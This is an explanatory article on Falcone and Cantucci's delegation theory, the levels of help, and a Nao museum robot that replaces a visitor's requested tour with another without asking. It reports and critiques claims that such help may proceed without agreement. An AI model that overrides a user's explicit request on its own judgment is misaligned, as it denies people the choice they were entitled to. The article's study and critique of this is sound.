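# Rino Falcone on trustworthiness and collaborative autonomy in human–robot interaction

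## Delegation, trust and the levels of help

Rino Falcone studies trust and cooperation, among people and among machines, at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, part of Italy's National Research Council (ISTC-CNR). He and Filippo Cantucci, an engineer at the institute, design robots that infer what a user wants and may therefore do something other than what the user asked, which they call intelligent help. In their museum experiments, a small humanoid robot named Nao picks a tour for each visitor, sometimes a different one from the tour the visitor requested. Most of the ideas in this work on human–robot interaction come from a 1990s theory of what happens when one agent relies on another to get something done.

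Falcone's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a physics degree from Rome's La Sapienza university. He has been a research director at the institute since 2010 and has headed it for much of the time since 2011. Cantucci has a master's degree in electronics engineering and, according to ISTC-CNR, ten years' experience in human–robot interaction and cognitive robotics, including work in healthcare, museums and search and rescue. Cantucci writes the software, and the two declare equal contributions in *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant* (2022), one of their museum papers.

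Falcone developed the underlying theory with Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at the same institute. The phrase "levels of help" goes back at least to their workshop paper *Levels of help, levels of delegation and agent modeling* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1996). In *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998), Castelfranchi and Falcone took the view that agents, autonomy and cooperation cannot be defined without first defining delegation. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) added the theory of adjustable social autonomy in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*. This theory deals with when and how far a helper's discretion should grow or shrink. The robot studies began with *A Computational Model for Cognitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). In *Towards trustworthiness and transparency in social human-robot interaction*, Cantucci and Falcone (2020) described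 a robot that chooses among the levels of help and explains its choice.

### Delegation and adoption

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, define delegation by the agents' mental states. An agent delegates when it needs or likes another agent's action and includes that action in its own plan. In weak delegation, there is no request or agreement. One agent exploits what another was going to do anyway, and the other may not know. For example, a passenger at a bus stop who does not wave down the bus because someone else is already waving has delegated the waving. Strict delegation rests on an agreement. The helper knows that the other agent is relying on it, accepts the task and commits itself to it, and each side knows that the other knows this.

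The counterpart of delegation is adoption. A helper adopts a goal when it takes the goal on because someone else has it, and keeps it only as long as that person does.

In the robot work both relations have five places:

Delegates(X, Y, C, τ, gₓ)

Adopts(Y, X, C, τ, gₓ)

In the first formula, X delegates the task τ to Y in the context C to bring about a result that includes or corresponds to X's goal gₓ. In the second, Y adopts τ for X in the context C to bring about a result that includes or corresponds to gₓ. The goal carries the subscript X in both formulas because Y is working toward X's goal rather than one of its own. In the museum, X is the visitor and Y is the robot.

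The task is a pair, τ = (α, p), in which α is an action and p is the state of the world that the action produces. People seldom mention both when they make a request. Someone who says "open the window" specifies the action and leaves the helper to work out the result, fresh air, while someone who says "it's stuffy in here" roughly specifies the result and leaves the action open. Falcone and Castelfranchi assume that whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and that whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, possibly one the delegator has never thought of.

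Y's discretion depends partly on how much of τ the request specifies. At one extreme, X specifies everything and expects Y only to carry it out. At the other, which the 1999 paper calls open delegation, X asks Y "to bring it about that" something is so, and Y must find a plan, choose between alternatives and execute its choice. People delegate openly to save effort, because they lack the skill, or because they do not know enough about the situation to specify the task in advance. Some openness always remains, since even a helper with complete instructions has to monitor and adapt its own movements. Y's autonomy also increases when X gives up checking the work or hands over more of the decisions.

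In the 2001 theory, the helper's autonomy can change during the task. Adjustment is "bilateral", meaning that both the user and the helper can increase or reduce that autonomy. A robot may take less discretion than the user offered if it finds the task beyond its abilities, or more if it sees a better solution.

### Trust, the decision to rely, and trustworthiness

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, trust is a set of attitudes that make delegation possible. For weak delegation, X trusts Y when X has the goal that τ be achieved, believes that Y has the power to achieve it, believes that Y will do so in time (and intends to, if Y can have intentions), and prefers to achieve it through Y. X decides to rely on Y when X also adopts the goals of having τ achieved through Y and of not doing τ itself. A visitor can therefore trust a robot to plan a good tour without delegating the task, and plan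 the tour alone instead.

Trust in this sense requires more than a good track record. In *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction*, Cantucci and Falcone (2023) adopt the view that trust involves a causal attribution. The person who trusts has some idea of what inside the other agent produces good results, and expects it to keep producing them. Trust can also vary across parts of a task. Someone who trusts a helper to find a plan but not to check its own work will hand over the planning and keep the checking. Falcone and Castelfranchi think this uneven trust determines how much a person delegates and what kind of delegation they choose. In the 2001 theory, a user therefore changes the autonomy they grant a helper because of a "crisis of trust". A helper changes its own autonomy because it disagrees with the trust it has received, having more or less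 confidence in itself or the circumstances than the user has.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in Y that warrant relying on it, whatever X thinks. Cantucci and Falcone name two kinds, the ability to do the task and the will or motivation to do it. But they define trustworthiness in terms of the human's perception of these qualities in the robot, which is already trust. Other work from the group keeps the two apart. In *The complex relationship between trusting and being trustworthy*, Falcone and Miceli examine how one person's trust can make another more trustworthy, a question that makes sense only if trust and trustworthiness are different. The difference matters for any experiment that asks people how they felt about a robot, because they could rate a charming but incompetent one highly.

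In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) argue that trustworthiness is not only a matter of accuracy, privacy or security, but increasingly depends on how well a system adapts to human agency. They also understand autonomy as the possibility of unexpected behaviour, including refusal. On this view, a robot that can depart from a request for the user's sake is more trustworthy than one that performs superbly but only does as it is told. Most people would probably assume instead that a trustworthy machine is a predictable one. Whether the paper's claim holds depends a good deal on which departures it covers.

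### The seven levels

The levels of help classify how the task Y adopts can differ from the task X delegated. The definitions below follow *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), a museum study from the same research programme. The right-hand column is only an illustration, in which a visitor asks a robot to plan a visit to a room with a famous Picasso.

| Level | What the helper does | Illustration |
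|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | Achieves only a sub-goal of the delegated task | Gets the visitor to the right floor and no further |
| Literal help | Adopts exactly what the user delegated | Plans the visit as asked |
| Over-help | Goes beyond what the user delegated without changing the user's plan | Plans the visit as asked and adds the painter's sketches next door |
| Critical help | Achieves the relevant results of the request but changes the plan or action | Gets the visitor to the painting at a quieter hour |
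| Critical sub-help | Achieves only a sub-goal, and changes the plan or action as well | Gets the visitor to the right floor, by a route the visitor did not choose |
| Critical over-help | Goes beyond the request and also changes the plan or action | Moves the visit to a quieter hour and adds the sketches |
| Hyper-critical help | Adopts a goal or interest that the user had not considered, and neither performs the delegated action nor delivers its result | Drops the visit for the sake of something else the visitor needs |

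Cantucci and Falcone list only the first six levels of help in their August 2022 paper. The 2023 study restores hyper-critical help, the level at which the helper takes most upon itself. The 1999 paper had already defined it in slightly weaker terms, under which the helper does not *totally* achieve the delegated results, which leaves room for achieving some of them. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, count it among the mismatches between delegation and help.

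The example of the Picasso room appears in both the 2023 study and the 2023 workshop paper. A museum visitor wears sensors that collect physiological data and asks the robot to plan a visit to the room. The robot might instead recommend Michelangelo's room, because the visitor loves the Italian Renaissance and the Picasso room is crowded, with a long wait. If the sensors show that the visitor's blood sugar has dropped, it might recommend a short stop at the museum's bar. If they show an abnormal heart rate, it might call a doctor or an ambulance. The example doesn't label these three responses by level of help, and they are harder to match to the levels than the definitions suggest.

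The ambulance case is easy to classify as hyper-critical help. The robot serves the visitor's interest in staying alive, which was not part of the request, and it neither plans the visit nor gets the visitor to the painting.

The level of help in the bar example depends on what happens after the stop. If the visitor eats something and then goes on to the Picasso as planned, the stop is over-help, because the robot has done what the visitor asked within a larger plan that includes the visitor's health. One could also call it critical over-help, if the detour counts as a change to the plan. If the visitor never gets to the Picasso, the help is hyper-critical, because the stop has replaced the task.

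Michelangelo's room is the hardest case to classify, and the closest to what the museum robot does in practice. If the visitor's goal gₓ was to see the Picasso itself, the robot has failed to achieve it and has served other interests instead (Renaissance art, a shorter wait), so this is hyper-critical help. If the visitor wanted an hour with great art and named the Picasso because it was the famous work in the museum, Michelangelo's room achieves the goal by another plan, and the same behaviour is critical help. Critical help has to preserve the "relevant results" of the request, and which results are relevant depends on how far up the visitor's hierarchy of goals one looks. The definitions don't specify how far that should be, and if the goal is as general as "have a nice day", almost any substitution counts as critical help.

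The three responses also differ in how much say the visitor has, which the levels do not capture. The first two are recommendations that the visitor can turn down, but the call for a doctor takes effect before the visitor has accepted or refused it.

### The case for going beyond the request

Falcone and Castelfranchi's argument for this kind of help starts from the user's limited knowledge of the domain and of what the helper can do. Some of the user's beliefs may also be false. The delegated task may then be impossible as stated, pointless or dangerous to the user's other goals, or there may be a better way to get what the user needs. A tool will carry out the request anyway, but a "real collaborator, not a simple tool" takes care of the user's interests. To do so, it has to recognise the goals and plans behind the request, reason about them and come up with alternatives. Cantucci and Falcone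 make the same distinction between a passive executor and an active collaborator.

To do this, a robot needs what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and goals to another agent and take them into account when deciding what to do. People routinely attribute mental states to one another and to many things that have no mind. Cantucci and Falcone want this to be mutual, since the user also has to understand the robot's behaviour in terms of its beliefs and goals. They doubt that most people can do this accurately yet, because such systems are so new.

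The robot's own reasoning follows the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model, which derives from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. A BDI agent has beliefs, which are its information about the world and other agents, and desires, which are states of the world it would like to bring about. It deliberates over its desires and commits to some of them as intentions. It then pursues these through plans made up of actions and sub-goals, while still reacting to changes around it. The model suits this robot because beliefs and goals are explicit items in the program, so it can store the goals it attributes to a visitor and reason about them directly.

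All this supports the claim that a good helper must understand the goal behind a request. It gives less support to the 2023 workshop paper's further claim that the robot may start such help by itself "without the need for negotiation, discussion, or agreement". The 1999 paper allowed the helper either to propose a different plan or to execute it directly, and the argument from ignorance gives no reason to prefer executing it. A robot that mentions the queue and offers Michelangelo instead uses its better knowledge and leaves the choice with the visitor. The case for acting first is that people often delegate because they lack the time, expertise or up-to-date information to decide for themselves, and a helper that refers every decision back to them defeats the purpose. This is a convincing reason to act first on an abnormal heart rate, but a much weaker one for choosing a room without asking.

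Falcone and Castelfranchi write that the more intelligent and autonomous a helper is, the less quickly and passively "obedient" it is, and the more likely the user is to get something unexpected. They call the resulting clashes collaborative conflicts, because they arise from the helper's wish to help more deeply and not from any interest of its own. Some concern the outcome, as when the helper changes one step and disrupts a larger plan that it could not see, or when the user does not believe that the new action will work. Others concern the helper's right to act, as when the user agrees that a robot's idea is good but objects that it was not the robot's place to act on it. In their 2023 list of conflicts between people and robots, Cantucci and Falcone add cases in which the user does not understand what the robot is doing or suspects that it is really working for somebody else.

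In 1999 Falcone and Castelfranchi expected most such conflicts to resolve quickly, since the user has normally *entitled* the helper to take the initiative, explicitly or implicitly. This means that both parties know, and know that they both know, that the user is committed not to oppose the helper's initiative or be surprised by it. The 2023 workshop paper retains some of this condition by requiring users to recognise and accept the robot's role, though they need not approve each action. Old colleagues can have such an understanding without stating it, but a museum visitor who met the robot five minutes ago has had little chance to form one.

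## How the robot models a visitor and decides whether to depart from the request

*Collaborative Autonomy* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022) describes how a museum robot uses a short conversation with a visitor to pick a tour. The paper presents a cognitive architecture, the design of a program that reasons with beliefs and goals, and a rule for choosing tours. The architecture allows for a detailed model of the visitor, but the rule that people tried out uses very little of it. The robot decides whether to depart from the visitor's request based on a rating of the tour.

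### From a conversation to a model of the visitor

The robot's belief base holds beliefs about the visitor, other people with a stake in the visit, the robot's own body (its battery, the temperature of its joints) and the rest of the world. A separate goal base starts out empty because the robot gets its goals by adopting tasks from users.

The belief base also contains a library of plans. Cantucci and Falcone write each plan as

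π = ⟨p, γ, λ, b⟩

where p is the state of the world that the plan produces, γ its preconditions, λ its constraints and b its body, a series of actions or sub-goals. In their 2023 workshop paper, a visitor who feels too hot asks for fresh air, and the robot has a plan for opening the window. The result p is fresh air in the room. The preconditions are that the robot is strong enough to open the window and can reach it. The constraints might include a museum rule against opening windows, the comfort of other visitors, or the danger that a low sill poses to small children. Some plans are abstract, as "move" covers both walking and driving, and others break down into smaller plans, as travelling consists of leaving, moving and arriving.

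Robots and humans share one library of plans in this model, so the robot can work out what a visitor might be planning just by looking up which plans contain the task the visitor delegated. But it also means the robot can't attribute to anyone a plan that its programmers didn't think of.

To model a particular visitor, the robot first builds a profile. The architecture allows for physical features such as age and gender, and social ones such as education, economic status and personal interests, which the robot may perceive, infer or ask about. The museum version is much narrower. Nao asks its questions aloud while the visitor also enters preferences on a screen, and Cantucci and Falcone reduce the answers to three items:

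profile = ⟨favourite period, disliked periods, level of detail⟩

The level of detail is how much the visitor wants to learn about each artwork. At a low level, the visitor sees basic facts such as the title, artist and technique. At a high level, the visitor also gets a longer description, which the robot can read aloud.

The robot then uses the profile to infer beliefs and goals that the visitor has not mentioned. Each possible belief has a suitability value, which measures how well it fits a given type of person. If the robot has concluded that someone is young and highly educated, likes Impressionism and hates ancient art, it attributes to them the beliefs with high suitability for such a person. Cantucci and Falcone call the results stereotypes, a term from early research on user modelling. They don't explain how a designer should set the suitability values. The quality of the whole model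 depends on these values, because the robot attributes the beliefs of a type even to a visitor who is unusual for that type.

The robot also uses suitability to choose active goals, which are goals the user did not delegate but the robot infers the user has or would welcome. It finds plans that would serve such goals along with the delegated one and ranks them by suitability. If two plans tie, the robot prefers the one that satisfies more goals. Suppose a visitor asks for Impressionism, and the library contains one plan that adds a Surrealism tour and another that adds both the tour and a talk on modern painting. If both have a suitability of 0.8, the robot chooses the plan with the talk. This tie-break is a questionable default when the extra goals are guesses.

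Finally, a setting called the robot's disposition limits how it may depart from the request. Under the "literal" disposition, the robot must pursue the goal that the user delegated but may change the plan, so despite its name this setting permits critical help. Under the "over" disposition, the robot may adopt a larger plan that includes the delegated task. The 26-person museum pilot used only the literal disposition, and its tour-selection rule does not use suitability values. The most ambitious part of the architecture therefore played no role in the robot's choices. That part is also the hardest to check, because the authors removed the pseudocode for selecting active goals during peer review of *Collaborative Autonomy*, on the grounds that the description in the text was sufficient.

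### The curators' side of the decision

The robot also models the museum's curators, who designed the exhibition. It builds its model of the visitor during the conversation, but its model of the curators is in the belief base from the start, though the curators can later change it by interacting with the robot. Cantucci and Falcone describe the choice of tour as a negotiation between the visitor and the curators, with the robot as mediator. This negotiation takes place entirely inside the program, where the robot compares its beliefs about the two sides and selects a tour, and the visitor cannot make a counter-offer.

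Participants in the pilot knew that the robot would choose the most suitable tour for them, but not that it might replace the period they had asked for. Cantucci and Falcone acknowledge in *Autonomous Critical Help provided by an Artificial Agent* (2022), a workshop version of the study, that the robot does not tell visitors about the curators' reasons and that visitors could hardly guess them. The fuller version of the experiment adds an explanation, but only after the visit.

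The curators' goals are represented by ratings attached to each tour. The virtual museum has one tour per artistic period, and each tour has three attributes. Its relevance (high, medium or low) reflects the originality of the works and their impact on the history of art. Its accuracy is the level of detail in the descriptions. Its category is a broader grouping such as modern art, following the Italian art historian Giulio Carlo Argan. The rule uses these categories to make its only assumption about visitors' tastes, that someone who likes Impressionism will probably prefer other modern art to ancient art.

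### The tour-selection rule

The rule's inputs are the three items in the profile. The robot looks up the attributes of the favourite period and lists the alternatives by removing the favourite and disliked periods from the full set of tours. It then checks six conditions in turn, which Cantucci and Falcone label C1 to C6.

| Condition | When it applies | What the robot recommends |
|---|---|---|
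| C1 | The favourite period has high relevance and the level of detail the visitor wants | The favourite period |
| C2 | The favourite period has high relevance but a different level of detail | The favourite period, at the curators' level of detail |
| C3 | An alternative has high relevance, the same category as the favourite and the level of detail the visitor wants | That alternative |
| C4 | An alternative has high relevance and the same category, but a different level of detail | That alternative, at the curators' level of detail |
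| C5 | An alternative is in the next or previous category, and its relevance is the level "immediately following" that of the favourite | That alternative |
| C6 | None of the above | A random alternative |

In C1 and C2, the robot gives the visitor the period they asked for, which counts as literal help in the papers even when the level of detail changes. In C3 to C6, it substitutes another period, which counts as critical help. In C5, "following" could mean one level higher or lower. Higher makes more sense, because the substitution is meant to offer something better.

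In the paper's worked example, a visitor asks for Cubism and has no interest in Greek art, Roman art or the art of the 1600s. Cubism has low relevance in this museum, so C1 and C2 fail. The robot then looks for a tour in the same category with high relevance and the level of detail the visitor chose. It finds Expressionism and recommends it under C3.

Some details of the example do not match the rest of the research. The visitor chooses a "medium" level of detail, although the design is described as having only two levels, high and low. That description is probably wrong, because Cantucci and Falcone's published results tables list "medium" for 12 of the 26 requests. The example also supposedly comes from a session with participant 21, but according to the tables, the robot sent this person to Surrealism.

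Two recommendations in the tables raise a more serious problem for the rule. One visitor asked for Romanticism and got Symbolism, so Romanticism can't have had high relevance, or C1 or C2 would have kept it. Yet the robot recommended Romanticism to a visitor who had asked for Impressionism. C3 and C4 require high relevance, so they could not have produced that recommendation. C5 could not have either, because it requires a neighbouring category, and Cantucci and Falcone put both periods in modern art. That leaves only the random choice in C6, unless somebody changed the ratings between visitors or the program did not follow the published rule.

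The paper's explanation of the rule also differs from its pseudocode. In the explanation, the robot looks for a C3 match among all the alternatives, and only if there is none does it try C4, and then C5. In the pseudocode, it tests each alternative against C3, C4 and C5 before moving to the next, and stops at the first period that meets any of them, so the outcome can depend on the order of the list.

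Suppose that a visitor asks for Cubism, which has low relevance, and wants a high level of detail. Two alternatives remain, with ratings invented for this illustration:

1. Baroque, in a neighbouring category, with medium relevance.
2. Expressionism, in the same category as Cubism, with high relevance and a high level of detail.

According to the explanation, the robot should recommend Expressionism under C3. In the pseudocode, it checks Baroque first. Baroque fails C3 and C4 because it is in the wrong category, but it passes C5 because medium is the next level above low, so the robot recommends it and never considers Expressionism. If the list were in the opposite order, the same visitor would get Expressionism. A C4 match can be chosen over a later C3 match in the same way, although the visitor then loses only the preferred level of detail.

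The random choice in C6 is also inside the loop, but it does less harm because the loop continues afterwards and a later match overrides the choice.

The error is easy to fix by searching the whole list for each condition in turn. It may be only in the pseudocode and not in the program itself, but outsiders can't check because Cantucci and Falcone did not release the program. When a reviewer of *Collaborative Autonomy* asked for the code, they replied that it was still changing as they developed it with a museum in Rome, and that the pseudocode was clearer.

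### Whether the rule gives a good reason to depart

Even with the loop corrected, the rule is a poor way to decide when a robot should depart from a user's request. The robot departs from it whenever the visitor's favourite period has less than high relevance. Nothing else the visitor says affects this decision. The disliked periods and the level of detail only help determine the replacement tour. If Cubism had less than high relevance, someone who has loved it for decades and someone who picked it on a whim would both be given a different tour.

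A high rating for Expressionism is some evidence that the tour is good, but not that this visitor would prefer it to Cubism. It is also unclear what the rating measures. If relevance means impact on the history of art, a low score for Cubism is very strange. Cantucci and Falcone elsewhere tie relevance to the museum's own collection, which makes more sense, because a museum might have only minor Cubist works. A visitor would probably want to know that, and might still choose to see them.

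C6 is harder to defend. The robot has already removed the favourite period from the list, so when it finds no good alternative, it cannot return to what the visitor asked for. Instead it recommends a random tour, which may have lower relevance than the favourite. Giving the visitor the favourite period after all would better serve both the visitor's request and the curators' ratings.

Critical help requires the robot to preserve the visitor's goal, and whether it has done so depends on how one describes that goal. If the goal is to see Cubism, none of the substitutions achieves it. If the goal is to see modern art, C3 and C4 achieve it for the Cubism visitor, but C5 doesn't. If the goal is to have a good visit, any tour might achieve it, including a random one. The same difficulty came up with Michelangelo's room, but here the program has to settle it and has no information for doing so,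 because Nao asks visitors which period they prefer but not why.

The pilot's instructions complicate this further. Participants knew that the robot would choose for them, so one could argue that they had delegated the choice of tour and mentioned Cubism only as a preference. Expressionism might then even count as literal help. The wording of the follow-up survey, however, treated the period they named as a choice, asking them to compare the recommendation with the period they had "initially chosen".

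Cantucci and Falcone's main defence is that curators usually aim to satisfy the visitor. A curator may want to guide people to an important collection that they have never heard of and whose value they can't judge. In their response to reviewers, Cantucci and Falcone say their robot is new because it asks for a request and then examines it critically in light of what the museum has to offer. The defence is a reasonable argument for giving curators' knowledge some weight, and people often hire human guides for the same reason. But it assumes that the curators' interests and the visitor's coincide, and the rule can't detect when they don't. A museum may also want to fill an unpopular wing or promote a new acquisition. If it entered those aims as high relevance, the robot would pursue them in the same way and still classify the result as help for the visitor.

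In other examples from the same research programme, the robot has better reasons for changing a plan. In the 2023 workshop paper, Cantucci and Falcone imagine a visitor in a wheelchair who asks for a tour that includes a newly decorated stone room. Literal help would put that room at the end of the tour, but the robot predicts a long queue there and a risk that the museum will close before the visitor gets in. It considers a priority pass, but because this could be unfair to the people waiting, it changes the order of the rooms instead. The literal plan would probably have kept the visitor from seeing a room they explicitly asked for, so the new plan almost certainly still serves their goal.

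The robot in *Redefining User Expectations* asks visitors how much crowding they can tolerate. When it provides critical help, it weighs the relevance of the artworks against simulated crowds in the rooms. It can also mix works from the visitor's favourite period with works from similar ones, so a visitor who asks for one period no longer gets either all of it or none. Because visitors state their crowding tolerance themselves, it is a better basis for changing the tour than an assumption about what they want. But the robot still assumes, without asking, that they would like to see highly relevant works from other periods.

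### Misreading, tutoring and asking first

*Redefining User Expectations* acknowledges that the robot may misinterpret the visitor, and that people may resent being tutored by a robot when they did not ask for it. Better sensors and profiles would reduce misreading, and in other work Cantucci and colleagues had a robot learn how far to trust its own reading of people. Even with these improvements, people could still object to the tutoring as paternalism, meaning interference with their choices for their own good. A visitor can object to losing the Cubism tour even if the robot is right that they would enjoy Expressionism more.

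Nao could instead ask first, telling the visitor that the museum's Cubism tour is weak and its Expressionism tour is excellent, and letting the visitor choose. It has just asked the visitor several questions, so another would take only a few seconds. Cantucci and Falcone's framework permits this, because an explanation can be part of the decision about how to help as well as follow it.

If the robot asks first, a visitor who knows nothing about Expressionism may turn down a tour they would have loved. The robot in the pilot also didn't ask because the study was designed to discover how people respond when a robot changes their request without negotiation. Cantucci and Falcone concede that doing so risks leaving the user dissatisfied. Studying people's responses is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't show that a museum should use such a robot.

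A more recent guide robot, Alter-Ego, does ask. Garello, Cocchella and colleagues (2025, *Next-Gen Museum Guides*) tested it in a maritime museum, using the language model GPT-4o mini to interpret requests and choose actions instead of hand-written beliefs and plans like Nao's. The robot is designed to move to a new area only after it and the visitor agree on the destination. After the first two stops, it encourages visitors to choose where to go (Garello, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025, *One Robot, Many Minds*). However, two visitors ended their tours by accident because the system misinterpreted an ambiguous phrase.

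## How visitors judged help they had not asked for

Cantucci and Falcone have run two experiments on how people react when Nao changes their request. In both, people were less satisfied with the robot's choice when it gave critical help than when it gave literal help. But in the second, larger experiment, they rated the tour itself more highly under critical help. People may therefore enjoy the result of a decision they didn't want the robot to make.

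### The 2022 pilot

The pilot had 26 participants aged 25 to 75, 20 of them men. Each had one session with Nao, took one tour of the virtual museum on a screen, and then answered five questions by telling the robot a number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The most important question was how satisfied they were with the robot's recommendation, given the period they had initially chosen. Another asked how much the recommendation had surprised them. The other three, about the length of the visit and the quality and number of the artworks, were meant to make people think about the tour as well as the robot, and Cantucci and Falcone did not analyse the answers.

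Eleven people got literal help and 15 got critical help.

| | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction with the recommendation | 4.36 | 3.00 |
| Rated the recommendation 4 or 5 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Rated the recommendation 3 or more | 10 of 11 (91%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Mean surprise | 1.27 | 4.07 |
| Mean rating of the artworks' quality | 3.91 | 3.87 |

Cantucci and Falcone report the 73% and the means in the first row. The other figures can be calculated from the individual answers, which they published in full.

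Three 2022 papers contain these results: an August journal paper, a workshop version by Cantucci and Falcone, and *Collaborative Autonomy*. They appear to report the same pilot, because the answers match row for row except for one person's rating of the length of the visit. They should count as one piece of evidence. A reviewer of *Collaborative Autonomy* noticed that parts of its text were very similar to the earlier journal paper. Cantucci and Falcone replied that it extended that paper, and they reduced the overlap.

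The gap in satisfaction is statistically significant. A t-test, which compares two averages, gives p = 0.010, so a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred such studies if the type of help made no difference. Because the ratings do not follow a bell curve, Cantucci and Falcone also ran a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the ratings, and got p = 0.007. The published effect size is d = 1.11, so the gap is slightly larger than one standard deviation. All three figures can be reproduced from the individual ratings.

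In their reply to a reviewer of *Collaborative Autonomy*, however, Cantucci and Falcone give d = 1.13 and a t-test p-value of 0.001. The difference in d is harmless, since weighting the two groups equally despite their different sizes gives 1.13. The p-value is ten times too small and is probably a typing error.

In the same reply, Cantucci and Falcone defend the sample size by arguing that 26 people are enough to detect an effect larger than one standard deviation, and that they found an even larger one. This defence is weak because only a very large gap can reach significance in such a small study, so a gap that does reach it probably overstates the real one. The 26 rows of answers also contain only 24 different participant numbers, with one number appearing twice in the critical group and another appearing in both groups. This may be a numbering mistake, but if two people took part twice,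 some answers are not independent, and both tests assume that they all are.

### Whether 73% liked critical help

Cantucci and Falcone conclude that 73% of those who got critical help evaluated it positively. They count a rating of 3, the midpoint of the scale, as positive. Of the 15 people, four rated the recommendation 1, four rated it 3, six rated it 4 and one rated it 5, so only seven rated it above the midpoint. Counted the same way as the 73%, the figure for literal help is 91%.

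Still, Cantucci and Falcone rightly point out that an average of 3 is not terrible for a change that came without warning or explanation.

A bigger problem is that people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. *Collaborative Autonomy* describes the pilot as a between-participants experiment, but the tour-selection rule decided who got which kind of help. Because the rule went by the museum's rating of each period, no favourite period appears in both groups. People who asked for Greek art, Gothic art or 16th-century Italian painting all got literal help, and people who asked for Cubism, Impressionism or Baroque all got critical help. The two groups might therefore differ in how easily they are pleased, or in how well the virtual museum caters to their tastes. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the question asks people to compare the recommendation with the period they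 chose.

Even in the literal group, four of the 11 members got their favourite period at a different level of detail from the one they wanted, which the rule allows (condition C2). They rated the recommendation 4.25 on average, compared with 4.43 for the other seven, so the change doesn't seem to have bothered them much.

Critical help included very different substitutions. Two people who asked for Baroque got Caravaggio, whose work is usually counted as the beginning of Baroque painting, and rated the recommendation 5 and 4. Someone who asked for 18th-century sculpture and got 18th-century painting gave it a 4. The other 12 ratings average 2.67. Three of the four people who gave the lowest rating had received both a different period and less detail than they wanted. There are far too few ratings to establish a pattern, but they suggest that people mind a substitution more the further it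 is from what they asked for.

Cantucci and Falcone did not analyse visitors' ratings of the artworks' quality, which were almost identical in the two groups. People who disliked the recommendation did not necessarily dislike what they saw. One person who asked for Baroque and got 15th-century painting gave the artworks a 5 and the recommendation a 1. The pilot can't show whether such visitors would have enjoyed their own choice more, because nobody was supposed to take both tours.

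### What the reviewers asked about the pilot

A reviewer of the August paper wanted a control group that used an audio guide, a tablet or nothing instead of the robot. Cantucci and Falcone replied that literal help served as the control. That is reasonable if the question is whether a robot should depart from requests, but it leaves open whether the museum needs a robot.

A reviewer of *Collaborative Autonomy* asked whether Nao had to be humanoid. Cantucci and Falcone cited research in which physical robots drew more favourable social responses than virtual agents. If that is right, the ratings call for some caution, because visitors gave them aloud to the robot they were rating. Politeness would presumably raise the scores for both kinds of help, so it casts more doubt on the claim that critical help was acceptable than on the comparison between the two groups.

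Another reviewer objected that the ratings were subjective and might change with different participants. Subjective ratings are hard to avoid in a study of satisfaction, but the concern about different participants is fair. Cantucci and Falcone acknowledge that they did not ask people about their knowledge of art or their experience with robots, and that they wrote their own questions instead of using a standard questionnaire.

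### The experiment at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni

The second experiment, published in December 2023 in *Redefining User Expectations*, was much better designed. Cantucci and Falcone worked with Marco Marini of the IMT School for Advanced Studies Lucca, who carried out the statistical analysis. They recruited 84 visitors at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition venue in Rome, who took part in a dedicated room after seeing the exhibitions. The artworks in the virtual museum were unrelated to those on display.

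Each visitor took two tours, one chosen through literal help and one through critical help, so the same people judged both kinds of help. This design removes the pilot's main weakness. About half of the visitors got literal help first.

Nao gave literal help by picking the most relevant artworks from the visitor's favourite period. When it gave critical help, it could also include works from similar periods, and it took simulated crowding into account. This departed less from the visitor's preference than the critical help in the pilot, where the robot replaced the whole period.

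The program simulated crowding by covering parts of an image with visual noise, as if other people were standing in front of the picture, and by playing background noise of varying loudness over Nao's descriptions.

After each tour, visitors rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with the quality of the visit and with the robot's choice. They also rated their surprise from −5 (strongly negative) through 0 (no surprise) to 5 (completely positive).

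| | Literal help | Critical help | Estimated effect of critical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour | 3.17 | 3.52 | β = 0.11, p < 0.001 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's choice | 3.82 | 3.48 | β = −0.09, p < 0.001 |
| Surprise | 3.25 | 3.49 | β = 0.76, p = 0.009 |

Critical help raised visitors' satisfaction with the tour by about 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 19%) but lowered their satisfaction with the robot's choice by about 9% (4% to 14%). Cantucci, Falcone and Marini had predicted that it would improve both. The estimates come from statistical models that allow for differences between individual visitors. The models for these two measures use a logarithmic scale, so the percentages are proportional changes.

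They had also predicted more surprise, and they consider that prediction confirmed. But the surprise scale combines how surprised visitors were with whether they liked it. Someone who was astonished and annoyed would score −5, far below someone who felt no surprise. A higher average therefore means that the surprise was more pleasant overall, not necessarily that it was greater. This also helps explain why visitors who were happier with the robot's choice reported higher surprise (β = 0.88, p < 0.001). In the pilot, where the question had no negative side, the four least satisfied people in the critical group were among the most surprised.

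The surprise figures may also contain a mistake. The published averages have standard deviations below 0.9, which are too small to fit the large standard error (0.29) of the model's estimate. The averages and the model may use different scales.

### Whether critical help made the tour better

The discussion in *Redefining User Expectations* describes the gain in tour satisfaction as independent of tour order. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone repeat this claim in *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario* (2024), a workshop paper on the same experiment. But the analysis in both papers shows that the effect of critical help depended significantly on the order (p = 0.003). Visitors who got critical help first rated that tour higher than the literal one (p < 0.001), while visitors who got literal help first showed no significant difference (p = 1.00). Both papers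 also print an impossible confidence interval for this result, from 0.06 to 0.03. Given the standard error, it should run from about 0.07 to 0.27.

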